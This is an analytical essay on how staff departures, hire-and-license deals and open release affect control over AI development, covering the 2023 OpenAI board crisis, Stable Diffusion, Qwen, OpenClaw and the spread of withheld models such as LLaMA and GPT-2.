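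News reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept adding their names. About 500 had signed at the outset and more than 700 by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The best figure is 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, which The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives for the end of the day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

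Sutskever was among those who changed sides. He publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and signed the letter demanding that the board reverse it.

On Tuesday Altman negotiated a new board with the remaining directors while exchanging messages with Microsoft about possible members. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two. Nadella described their input as suggestions. But Altman asked the Microsoft executives "can you guys live with it?" when he proposed a board that included the economist Larry Summers, whom Smith considered "too risky".

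OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed on alongside Summers and the new chair, Bret Taylor. The old board won at least one concession, because Altman had agreed that Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal.

### What made the threat credible

OpenAI's directors had reason to take the staff's letter threatening to resign seriously because the staff had somewhere else to go, where they could do similar work without giving up their pay.

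Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's cloud computing and had built supercomputers for it, whereas staff who joined a start-up would have had to wait for it to raise money and obtain chips. Other employers were recruiting too. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined him. That offer might have attracted individuals, but Microsoft was a much more plausible place to continue the whole project.

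Microsoft's investments had also given it a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, access to OpenAI's know-how and the right to place 20 of its own employees inside the company. Nadella had pressed for the know-how in 2022, writing that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". Courthouse News Service's *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his testimony that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the technology if OpenAI had imploded.

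A group that moves to an ordinary rival has to leave its old employer's code behind and may face a trade-secret lawsuit. Because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, OpenAI's staff could probably have continued working there with much of the technology they knew. At that time, the licence excluded any technology developed after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI that surpasses people at most work. The two companies might have argued about what else it excluded, but OpenAI would have had few staff left to handle the dispute.

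Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. This averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk too, but they would have been little deterrent, because Microsoft was prepared to replace the shares that staff would forfeit by leaving, and their OpenAI shares might become worthless if the company collapsed.

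The staff also organised very quickly, because they all worked for one company and already had leaders in Altman and Brockman. The first few people to sign such a letter risk their jobs if nobody joins them, but once 500 colleagues have signed, the next person risks very little. Someone indifferent to Altman might still have signed to avoid being left at a nearly empty company. California's ban on non-competes meant the staff could have started at Microsoft almost at once.

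The 747 signatures do not mean that 747 people would have left, because the wording did not commit anyone to leaving and the board gave way before anyone had to decide. The people making the offers also had doubts. Nadella said that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Altman testified that the idea of doing pure research at Microsoft had tempted him, but that he cared about OpenAI's mission and people.

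### Why the board gave way

Sutskever's testimony is the clearest evidence that the threat changed a director's vote. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. When they did, he backed Altman's return because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Hetzner likewise concluded that the risk of losing the staff had ended the crisis.

The threat could work only on people who wanted OpenAI to survive. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would contradict its mission. By his account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, a view that would leave a director with much less reason to give in.

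But the board could not have stopped the work by holding out. OpenAI would have kept its weights, its name and the authority to cancel its own training runs, but Microsoft would have had most of the staff, the chips and a licence to much of the technology. Development would have moved to a company outside the board's control. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned at the time that if OpenAI failed, its teams would scatter and competition would increase.

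A board needs its staff far more to direct a project than to stop one. Shutting down servers takes few people, and a mass resignation might even make a pause easier to maintain. OpenAI's directors could not in practice have stopped the project, because Microsoft could have continued it elsewhere. They had also dismissed Altman to change who ran the company, and a new chief executive would have needed staff to run it.

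Better preparation might have helped the board. Sutskever testified that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice. The directors gave staff and investors very little explanation, and Nadella said he never got a clear account of what Altman had done. With a fuller explanation, some employees might have sided with the board, or at least waited. The board would still have faced Microsoft's offer and the staff's financial interest in keeping the company together.

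### What the staff were defending

Staff will not necessarily use their leverage to make a developer more cautious. The directors had objected to Altman's resistance to oversight, and Sutskever had listed safety among the complaints in his memo. But the staff sided with Altman and forced out most of the board.

The letter also does not show that the signatories opposed caution. They could have signed to protect their shares, their colleagues, Altman or OpenAI's mission as they understood it. They had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not explain themselves.

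Staff whose main concern was safety had much less success when they were later dissatisfied. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the Superalignment team, which he had helped lead and which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team at the end of that year. Rosie Campbell, a member, testified that OpenAI offered the team the chance to look for other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her continue her work, so she left. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. The departures did not make OpenAI restore either team.

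These teams were small, and OpenAI could keep training and selling its models without them. Researchers who believed a new model was dangerous would have more leverage if the engineers who trained and ran it joined them. They would also need a reason to think leaving would help. If they all moved to a competitor and trained a similar model there, their old employer might pause, but the competitor would probably develop the same capability.

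### Groups that did leave

Anthropic began with a group departure from OpenAI. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left in December 2020 because, in Drew's account, they disagreed with the company about how to run an AI start-up given the technology's rapid progress and potential risks. They founded Anthropic with five other former OpenAI leaders. Dario Amodei seems to have first tried to change OpenAI from within. Sutskever recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and that Altman neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's conditions, though Sutskever did not know exactly what they were.

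OpenAI grew much larger after they left. In March 2021 it closed an investment of up to $2 billion from Microsoft. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, gained 100 million users within two months and received another $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have done better, or behaved differently, if the group had stayed. The founders gained control of their own project but gave up their influence inside OpenAI and created one of its strongest competitors.

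Staff have also moved in the opposite direction, from a start-up to an established developer. Murati left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. In January 2026, three members of the start-up's founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had been arranging the hires for several weeks. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that another researcher was about to follow them.

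A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the main reason was money, since OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The article also mentions the start-up's limited access to chips and some frustration over its unclear product plans, although the same researcher said Thinking Machines had recently resolved that problem. The researcher suspected that OpenAI wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. This is one person's guess, but it suggests that a small group's departure can hurt a company's fundraising as well as deprive it of the group's work.

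Thinking Machines kept operating but continued to lose founders. Lilian Weng, who left in the summer of 2026, was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios. The effect of the January departures on the company's research is hard to measure because it had released only one product by then, Tinker, a tool for adapting open models. A company at that stage depends heavily on its founders' plans and has few finished products to sustain it while it replaces them.

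Jeff Dean and his three colleagues left Google on friendlier terms when they founded Discovery Loop in August 2026. According to *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, tried to persuade them to stay before giving his approval. Google's stake gives it a share of any profits, but Google agreed to supply computing power only for the first year, so its influence as a supplier may fade if Discovery Loop then finds chips elsewhere.

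The four left Google, apparently without demanding any change in return for staying. Google still released Gemini 4 in October. It had thousands of other engineers and its own chips to rely on, which Thinking Machines lacked when its founders left.

In all these cases the original developer survived. The departing groups mainly changed the number of capable competitors or their relative strength. OpenAI in 2023 was different because almost all its staff threatened to leave at once for a single employer that already had the chips and the licence.

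### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In a hire-and-license deal, a large company hires a start-up's key staff and pays the start-up for permission to use its technology. Recruiting the staff one by one would give the company no rights to the start-up's code and could lead to a lawsuit over trade secrets. Buying the whole start-up would be slow, and competition authorities might block it.

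| Arrangement | People | Code and weights | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff resign together | Move to a new employer or start-up | Stay with the old employer | Continues with fewer staff |
| Takeover | Buyer becomes their employer, unless they resign | Buyer gains control of them | Buyer owns it |
| Hire-and-license deal | Key staff move to the large company | Start-up keeps them; the large company may use what it licensed | Stays separate and receives a payment |

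Microsoft made one of the first prominent deals of this kind in March 2024 with Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. Microsoft hired two of the co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the roughly 70 staff. Press reports put the price at about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company and kept its code and the right to license its models to others. Under a new chief executive, it turned from its chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

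Inflection therefore kept control of its copies of its existing models and could still run and sell them. But it lost most of its ability to develop them, because the people who knew best how to train the next model worked for Microsoft. The payment gave investors some of their money back, which they would not have received if the same people had simply resigned.

Google DeepMind agreed a smaller deal with Contextual AI in May 2026. According to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026), Google would pay about $100 million to license the start-up's technology and hire more than 20 researchers, including the chief executive and co-founder, Douwe Kiela. That is no more than $5 million per researcher, including the licence fee. Because Google was licensing the technology, Contextual could keep its code and remain a separate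 company, but it would have to continue without its chief executive and many of its researchers.

Competition authorities may treat such a deal as more than recruitment. In September 2024, Britain's regulator decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger it could review, but cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. A start-up's leaders normally have to agree to the licence, whereas staff can resign without their employer's consent. But the leaders may have little choice if the key people will leave anyway and the licence is the only way to be paid for losing them.

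Microsoft's 2023 plan to hire OpenAI's staff would have produced something close to a hire-and-license deal without the board's agreement. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it needed only the people. A developer that gives an investor broad rights to its technology therefore gives its own staff more power, because they can leave for that investor without starting again.

A company that hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology can keep using the technology after the staff leave. Google's 2024 deal to bring back Noam Shazeer included a licence from his start-up, Character.AI. When Shazeer left for OpenAI, Google could still use what it had licensed and what he had taught his colleagues, but it could not license his future judgement.

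### If AI does more of the research

Axios reports that researchers who worry automation will make their expertise less valuable also expect it to weaken their bargaining power. OpenAI reportedly rehired Weng to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If this work succeeds, it could make the researchers who did it less valuable.

The reasoning is sound but limited. If agents did most of the research, a board in the position of OpenAI's in 2023 might be able to ignore a letter from 97% of the staff, as long as the remaining 3% could keep the project going.

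But the leverage of a departing group depends on how easily the developer could replace its members, and their number is only a rough guide to that. Suppose the laboratory that trained model M automates the work of 50 of its 60 staff. If the other ten do routine checks, the laboratory can replace them and they have almost no leverage. If they are the only people who can decide which experiments the agents should run and notice when the results are misleading, five resignations could hold M back as much as thirty did before the automation. Ten people can also agree on a joint threat in one conversation, without circulating a letter.

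Automation could also make it easier to leave. A few researchers who once needed 100 engineers to build a competing model might need only AI agents and a lot of chips, which they could rent if an investor would pay and a supplier had spare capacity. Staff would then be less able to disrupt their old employer by leaving, but more able to reproduce its capability elsewhere.

Companies still pay senior researchers very large sums, which suggests that these researchers have not lost their leverage yet. The prediction could still be right. People who expect their skills to lose value have good reason to move while the offers last, and employers may pay most for the researchers who can complete the automation. Ordinary engineers are likely to lose leverage first, because agents can already do much of their coding. The 2023 letter depended on those engineers, since a few famous employees could not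 have threatened to leave the company without a workforce.

If researchers become easier to replace, more power will pass to whoever controls the computers and the weights. That could be a careful board, which would find it easier to dismiss a chief executive it did not trust. It could equally be a chief executive who wanted to release a model over the staff's objections, or a cloud company whose machines the board and the chief executive both depended on.

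## Stable Diffusion, Qwen and OpenClaw: open release and departures in one project

Stable Diffusion, Qwen and OpenClaw were all released openly, and each has had a leading technical figure leave. Stable Diffusion is a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models. OpenClaw is a program that runs on a person's own computer and lets a language model carry out tasks there, such as answering email. Users send it instructions through apps like WhatsApp and Telegram.

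### Stable Diffusion: two companies with the same weights

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Researchers at LMU Munich and Runway, a company that makes video software, found a way to do this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computing power. They called the method latent diffusion and published it with their code before Stable Diffusion existed.

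Several organisations then built Stable Diffusion together. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. The non-profit LAION provided the dataset, and Stability, a start-up, trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Stability thus provided the computing, which was the most expensive part, but employed neither of the project's leaders. The finished model could run on a home graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory.

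Stability released the weights to the public in August 2022 but held back the next version, 1.5. Its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote in October that the company wanted to deal with concerns about harmful uses first. Runway also had the 1.5 weights and published them on Hugging Face on October 20.

Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability had described the release as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face had not yet received a formal legal request and didn't know what agreements, if any, existed between Stability and the company that released the model. It left the model up, put a warning on the page and asked both companies to reply in public.

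Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach. He named Esser and Rombach as the model's developers, pointed out that the original had been released under an open licence and thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

### Why Stability's claim was weak

Paying for a training run doesn't by itself make a company the owner of the resulting model. A contract with Runway could have given Stability the sole right to publish new versions, but neither company publicly produced one. Without such a contract, Stability would have had to justify claiming sole ownership of a model whose development a Runway researcher had co-led. Stability's own launch announcement, which credited Esser and Rombach, would have supported Runway's case.

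The earlier licence further limited Stability's control. Developers had built version 1.5 by continuing to train the weights of version 1.2. The licence on those weights, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, irrevocably allowed people to distribute modified versions.

The licence allowed Runway to train and publish its own continuation of version 1.2, but it didn't oblige Stability to publish a continuation that Stability had made, and it didn't determine who had made version 1.5. If Stability had done all the extra training and Runway had promised to keep the result private, Stability might still have had a claim for breach of contract. Some users in the Hugging Face discussion therefore went too far when they concluded that nobody could steal version 1.5 because anyone was free to distribute a derivative.

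Even so, a successful claim would have gained Stability very little, because the version it was trying to withhold was only a modest improvement on version 1.4, which was already public. People had quickly learned to switch off version 1.4's filter for sexual images. Runway could also have rented chips and trained the public weights further to make another version.

One user complained instead that Runway should at least have chosen another name, so that people wouldn't mistake its version for Stability's. Stability might have done better with a trademark dispute. But the name had also belonged to a joint project, and people around the world had downloaded the model before anyone could have settled the question.

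Stability released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Many users disliked the change, and some also found it harder to imitate particular artists with the new version. Stability couldn't make them switch from version 1.5, and many kept using it for years.

### Runway deletes its copy

In August 2024, Runway deleted its pages on Hugging Face, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, without giving a public reason. The deletion did not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

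In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images. It recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards, where feasible. This was an obvious reason to remove the model, but it is unclear whether it influenced Runway.

Many programs downloaded the model automatically from Runway's page, and after the deletion they stopped working until somebody changed the address. But users who had already saved the weights put them back on Hugging Face. One of these pages belongs to an account named after the model and is labelled as a mirror with no connection to Runway. As with WizardLM-2, the original publisher could remove its own upload but not the copies.

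Microsoft acted within hours, whereas Runway's page had been up for almost two years before it came down. By then people had built many derivative models and tools around version 1.5. A takedown in October 2022 would have been too late to recall every copy, but it might have kept the model from becoming the standard starting point for other people's work.

### The authors start again

Stability later hired Rombach, Esser and others who had worked on latent diffusion. They designed Stable Diffusion 3 there and described it in a March 2024 paper. That month Forbes reported that Rombach had left along with Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, two of his co-authors on the original latent diffusion paper. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive a few days later.

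In August 2024 Rombach, Esser and several former colleagues launched Black Forest Labs, a company based in Freiburg, Germany, and San Francisco. It started with $31 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), and its first model, FLUX.1, was ready at launch.

FLUX.1 had 12 billion weights and built on the kind of design that the Stable Diffusion 3 paper described. Anyone could read that paper, and larger companies had far more chips, but the people who wrote it needed only about five months to turn its ideas into a model that many users preferred to Stability's. This is one of the clearest public examples of tacit knowledge, although the founders may have done some of the planning before they left.

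Black Forest Labs could use what the paper had made public without Stability's permission, and it didn't need the Stable Diffusion weights because it trained its own. Stability still had its models and the Stable Diffusion name, but the team most likely to improve those models had left and become a competitor.

The new company gave away less than Stability had. It offered the strongest version of FLUX.1 only as a hosted model. It published the weights of two other versions, one for non-commercial use and a faster one under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

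Black Forest Labs has continued to release open-weight models. In October, it announced a model with 5.6 billion weights (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026), which anyone can download under the company's own "Kommunity" licence. The model beat larger open models in the company's internal tests, and some configurations run on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The full FLUX 3 Image model is a separate product.

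In December the company introduced a newer and faster model, which customers use through an API. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), companies can also license FLUX weights, train them on their own data and run them on their own machines. This gives customers most of the practical benefits of open weights, while the developer knows who has a copy and has a contract with each of them. A customer could still leak the weights, but the developer would have far fewer possible sources to investigate than after a public release.

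Rombach, now the company's chief executive, still supports openness. In June 2026 he urged G7 leaders to make open and responsible AI development the norm, according to Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). But his company's releases suggest that he, or at least his investors, also learned from Stability's experience. Black Forest Labs has raised more than $450 million, and a funding round in December 2025 valued it at $3.25 billion. It had about 100 staff by October 2026.

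### What became of Stability AI

Stability published a medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024, about three months after the departures. Users mocked it for drawing people with tangled limbs, and some objected to its licence. The following month, Stability relaxed the licence to let organisations with less than $1 million in annual revenue use the model commercially for free. It released an improved model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, in October.

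The team had designed the model before leaving, so the departures may not explain the poor release. Users suspected that Stability had filtered too many images of bodies out of the training data, and the published version was also smaller than the largest one in the paper. The departures may have left fewer people to notice or fix the fault, but nobody outside the company can tell.

Stability was also running out of money. The Information reported that the company lost more than $30 million in the first three months of 2024 on revenue of less than $5 million. In June new investors rescued it and appointed Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual effects business, as chief executive. By late 2025 Stability was working with large media companies, including Electronic Arts and Warner Music Group, on tools for games and music.

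Stability survived and could still choose its products, licences and customers, but it was no longer the company that most people looked to for the next open image model. Open release probably contributed to both its fame and its financial trouble, since other companies could sell services based on Stable Diffusion without paying for its training. The financial trouble gave the researchers a reason to leave, so it is very hard to say how much of the decline came from open release and how much from the departures.

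### Qwen: a leader leaves a company that can replace him

Early on March 4, 2026, Junyang Lin, the technical lead of Qwen, announced on X that he was stepping down. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reports that several other team members resigned at about the same time. Lin had joined Alibaba in 2019 and led Qwen since 2022.

According to an AI-generated digest that Caixin published alongside the profile, Lin disagreed with Alibaba about how to organise the work. He wanted to keep pre-training and post-training closely connected and to give the Qwen team more control over its computing systems, while Alibaba's cloud business was focusing more on products for particular industries. The digest gives the wrong year for Lin's resignation, so its other details may also be wrong.

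The digest also reports that Binyuan Hui, who had led Qwen's programming model, had joined Meta in January, and that Bowen Yu, who led post-training, had left. Hao Zhou, a former senior researcher at Google DeepMind, took over Yu's responsibilities. Alibaba had therefore lost the leaders of several parts of the project within a few months, but it could replace at least one of them with an experienced researcher from a leading competitor.

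DoNews' *林俊旸*, a page of news summaries about Lin, reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, responded on March 5 by promising to keep publishing open models, spend more on AI research and recruit more staff. He also set up a group to support developing Alibaba's foundation models, the general-purpose models its products depend on.

Qwen stayed with Alibaba when Lin left. In August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that will build agents for office work and for physical machines such as robots. Two venture capital firms, Gaorong Ventures and HSG, led the investment, and Tencent, one of Alibaba's main competitors, also invested. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) reports that another investor was a fund of about $1.4 billion financed entirely by the Shanghai government.

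Although Chinese law allows non-competes, Lin announced his company only five months after leaving. His skills may now help Tencent and Shanghai more than they help Alibaba. The Chinese government has lost very little, because Lin still works in China and the state owns part of his company.

### Alibaba opens one flagship and closes the next

Lin had been a prominent advocate of open models, so when he left, outsiders wondered whether Alibaba would stop publishing Qwen's weights. *千问前负责人另起炉灶，腾讯、高榕押注下一代智能体* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Bloomberg report, links his exit to doubts inside Alibaba about its open-source strategy. But Caixin's digest attributes that strategy mainly to Jingren Zhou, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, who stayed.

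In August Alibaba seemed to become more open. It launched Qwen3.8-Max, then its most capable model, and promised to publish the weights the following week. 于 (2026), in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*, notes that Alibaba had never before opened a model in its top tier, Max. On August 12, 凤凰网 reported that Alibaba was letting developers customise the model, which suggests it kept the promise.

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion of them at each step. This reduces the calculations needed for each word, but a computer must still hold all the weights in memory, so few outsiders other than commercial hosts can run the full model.

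Alibaba then launched Qwen4-Max in November as a hosted model at $1.50 per million input tokens, without publishing the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen3.8-Max did have open weights, but the Max models before it were hosted only, like Qwen4-Max.

The sequence suggests that management, not Lin, had the final say on what to publish. Alibaba kept Qwen open when he left, released its flagship model openly five months later, in August, and then closed its best model, Qwen4-Max, three months after that. The August release would be hard to explain if Lin's influence had kept Qwen open. Commercial considerations probably explain the changes better, though Alibaba may also have found it easier to close Qwen4-Max without him.

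The releases also show that Alibaba could continue developing Qwen, but they are weaker evidence that the departures did no damage. According to 于, Qwen3.8-Max used the architecture of Qwen 3.5, which the team had developed before Lin left. Lin and his colleagues had therefore made some of the decisions behind Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen4-Max is a better test because it belongs to a new generation, although work on it could also have begun before March.

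No outside group appears to have taken over Qwen's main line of development, although outsiders have made more than 200,000 derivatives of the models, according to Caixin's digest. As long as Alibaba kept producing new versions, few people had a reason to pay for a rival successor. Qwen4-Max might have given them a reason to. But it has the same number of weights as Qwen3.8-Max, so any improvement must come from its design, data or training, which outsiders don't get from the older model's weights. A business that wants an open model of this size can more easily switch to Kimi K3 than pay for a successor.

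### OpenClaw: the creator changes employer and stays in charge

OpenClaw began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer. It uses a separate language model to turn a user's request into steps, which OpenClaw then carries out on the user's computer. Steinberger published the code under the permissive MIT licence.

Steinberger first lost control of the project's name. He had called it Clawdbot, and Anthropic objected that this was too close to Claude, the name of its model. He renamed the project in January 2026 but could keep all the code, because the objection concerned only the name.

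Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, after spending the previous week talking to the major AI developers in San Francisco. He could have turned OpenClaw into a company, but he had already spent 13 years building one and did not want to do it again. He said OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open, and that OpenAI had promised to let him spend time on it.

OpenAI could get what it wanted from OpenClaw by hiring one person. It didn't need to license the code as well, because the MIT licence already let OpenAI and all of its competitors use it.

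OpenClaw announced the foundation in the summer of 2026 as an American non-profit with a full-time staff. The announcement lists six engineers and four people handling partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. David Morin, an investor, was the first board member from outside the project.

The announcement gives less detail about who could overrule whom. It does not list the whole board or identify the owner of the OpenClaw trademark, although trademark ownership decided the dispute over NATS. It is much clearer on technical matters, stating that "Peter keeps making the calls". The person with the most influence over OpenClaw is therefore an OpenAI employee. OpenAI also donates to the foundation, supplies it with computing power for running models and has set up an internal team under Steinberger to work on shared improvements.

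Steinberger has said on X that OpenAI hired him and not OpenClaw, and that the foundation has sponsors instead of owners. That is true legally, but OpenAI still has influence. If OpenAI gave Steinberger other work, the project would lose its main decision-maker, at least for a while. He would also have a conflict of interest if he had to choose between a feature that suited OpenAI and one that suited its competitors, even if he tried to be fair.

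That influence has limits. OpenClaw names the University of Michigan as its largest donor. Tencent pays full-time maintainers, Microsoft contributes changes, and Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, has a team that includes a core maintainer. Red Hat also began sponsoring the foundation in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Together, these organisations have enough experienced people to start a credible fork, so OpenAI would gain little by trying to stop the project.

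OpenClaw is therefore less exposed than Linkerd, whose core maintainers all worked for one start-up, but one person still holds most of the authority over OpenClaw's technical decisions.

Development has continued. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes a large update at the end of August that let several people work with the same agent and added stronger permissions, isolation and records of what agents do. Another OpenClaw release, *v2026.10.1*, added full backups and other features. Public interest had fallen far below its March peak, but that is common after a sudden craze and doesn't mean the project was in trouble.

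Security problems also led other programmers to build alternatives such as NanoClaw. Franzen found that OpenClaw 2.0 could now match many of their protections, but did not necessarily enable them by default. As with published weights, users decide when to update and which protections to switch on.

Users also need a model. Most of the strongest ones are hosted, and their developers can refuse or limit requests from OpenClaw. But Nvidia offers a package that installs OpenClaw together with open models that run on the user's own hardware. People who use it can keep running the agent they already have without relying on OpenClaw's maintainers or a model company, although the model may be weaker.

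### The three projects compared

| | Stable Diffusion | Qwen | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the weights or code | Stability and Runway, then anyone who downloaded them | Anyone, for the open models; Alibaba alone for Qwen4-Max | Anyone, under the MIT licence |
| Who left | Rombach, Esser and colleagues, who founded Black Forest Labs | Lin, who founded Pragmatik Labs, and several colleagues | Steinberger joined OpenAI but still leads the project |
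| What the organisation could still decide | Stability could direct and license its later models but couldn't keep version 1.5 private | Alibaba could hire replacements, train new models and choose which to publish | The foundation can hire staff and raise money; Steinberger makes most technical decisions |
| What continued without it | Copies and derivatives of version 1.5; the authors' work, as FLUX | Copies and derivatives of the open models | Existing installations, and any fork that someone chooses to maintain |
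| Control of copies | Lost | Lost for published models, kept for Qwen4-Max | Given up from the start |
| Control of development | Kept for its own models, with a weaker team | Kept | Shared between the foundation, Steinberger and several employers |
| Control of the capability | Lost to Black Forest Labs and others | Never exclusive, since competitors had similar models | Never exclusive, since anyone could copy the code |

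In all three projects, people could keep using what had already been published, whatever happened to the staff. The departures affected who would make the next version. Alibaba had the money and chips to continue developing Qwen and could recruit from DeepMind. Stability lost its best-known researchers while it was short of cash. OpenClaw's creator changed employer but kept his role in the project, so his move raised the question of whether it would stay independent more than whether it could survive without him.

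Open release benefited the researchers who developed Stable Diffusion, and their departure weakened Stability. Their published work made them famous, let investors judge their ability and gave them methods they could legally reuse. A researcher whose best work is secret has more trouble proving its value to investors and is more likely to be sued for reusing it. Open publication may therefore make it easier for staff to leave, even though they have fewer secrets to take with them.

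### What three famous cases cannot prove

A single project can disprove a claim that something never happens. Qwen shows that a developer can lose a celebrated technical lead and still release new flagship models within the year. Stable Diffusion shows that a company can pay to train a model and still fail to keep it private.

These three projects cannot show how often such events happen, because they drew attention for being popular and for having something dramatic happen to them. Journalists are unlikely to write about a little-known developer that publishes a model, loses two engineers and carries on, or about researchers who leave a developer, fail to raise money and go back to ordinary jobs. Black Forest Labs is therefore probably a poor guide to how departing teams usually fare.

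The cases also don't separate the effects of open release from those of departures. That would require comparing Stability with a similar company that published its models and kept its researchers, and with another that kept its models private but lost its researchers. No such companies exist, and Stability's financial trouble would have complicated the comparison anyway. It is particularly uncertain whether OpenClaw's case applies to AI models, because programmers can continue developing its code on ordinary computers.

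The evidence from Qwen and OpenClaw also covers a much shorter period. Stable Diffusion has been public for more than four years, long enough for Stability AI to rise, nearly fail and recover under new owners. Lin left Alibaba nine months ago, and the OpenClaw Foundation is a few months old. It is not yet known how good Qwen's later generations will be, or whether the foundation would act independently in a dispute with OpenAI.

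A better study would choose its projects before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers could list every organisation that had published a model above a certain size by a given date, record which lost senior staff over the next two years, and check which were still releasing competitive models. Avelino and colleagues did something similar for ordinary open-source software. Researchers studying AI models would have far fewer projects to count, and they would still need a way to tell whether a developer that stopped publishing models had also stopped developing them.

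## Whether a developer can withhold or pause a model alone

A developer that keeps its weights private can control the copying and development of its own model, but not whether others reach the same capability. A developer acting alone can therefore only delay the capability's spread.

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which its staff used "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 could therefore still help Anthropic build later models. A developer that pauses its research gives up that benefit too.

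### How a withheld capability spreads

A developer cannot recall leaked or stolen weights any more than it can recall weights it has published. Meta announced the first LLaMA models on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On March 3, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but within about ten days programmers had the smallest model running on laptops, and a Stanford team had trained a derivative, Alpaca, for less than $600.

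Meta had sent the files to many people, any of whom could pass them on. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers also leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. Weights that never leave the developer's servers are harder to take, though researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack them in 2024. Because the files are so large, one defence is to limit how much data can leave those servers.

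Other developers can also rebuild the capability without the weights. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on February 14, 2019. It published only a much smaller version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model on November 5. But Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, had already published their own model of the same size on August 22, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and had to recreate the training data, but they did not have to invent anything because OpenAI's paper had explained the method.

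OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

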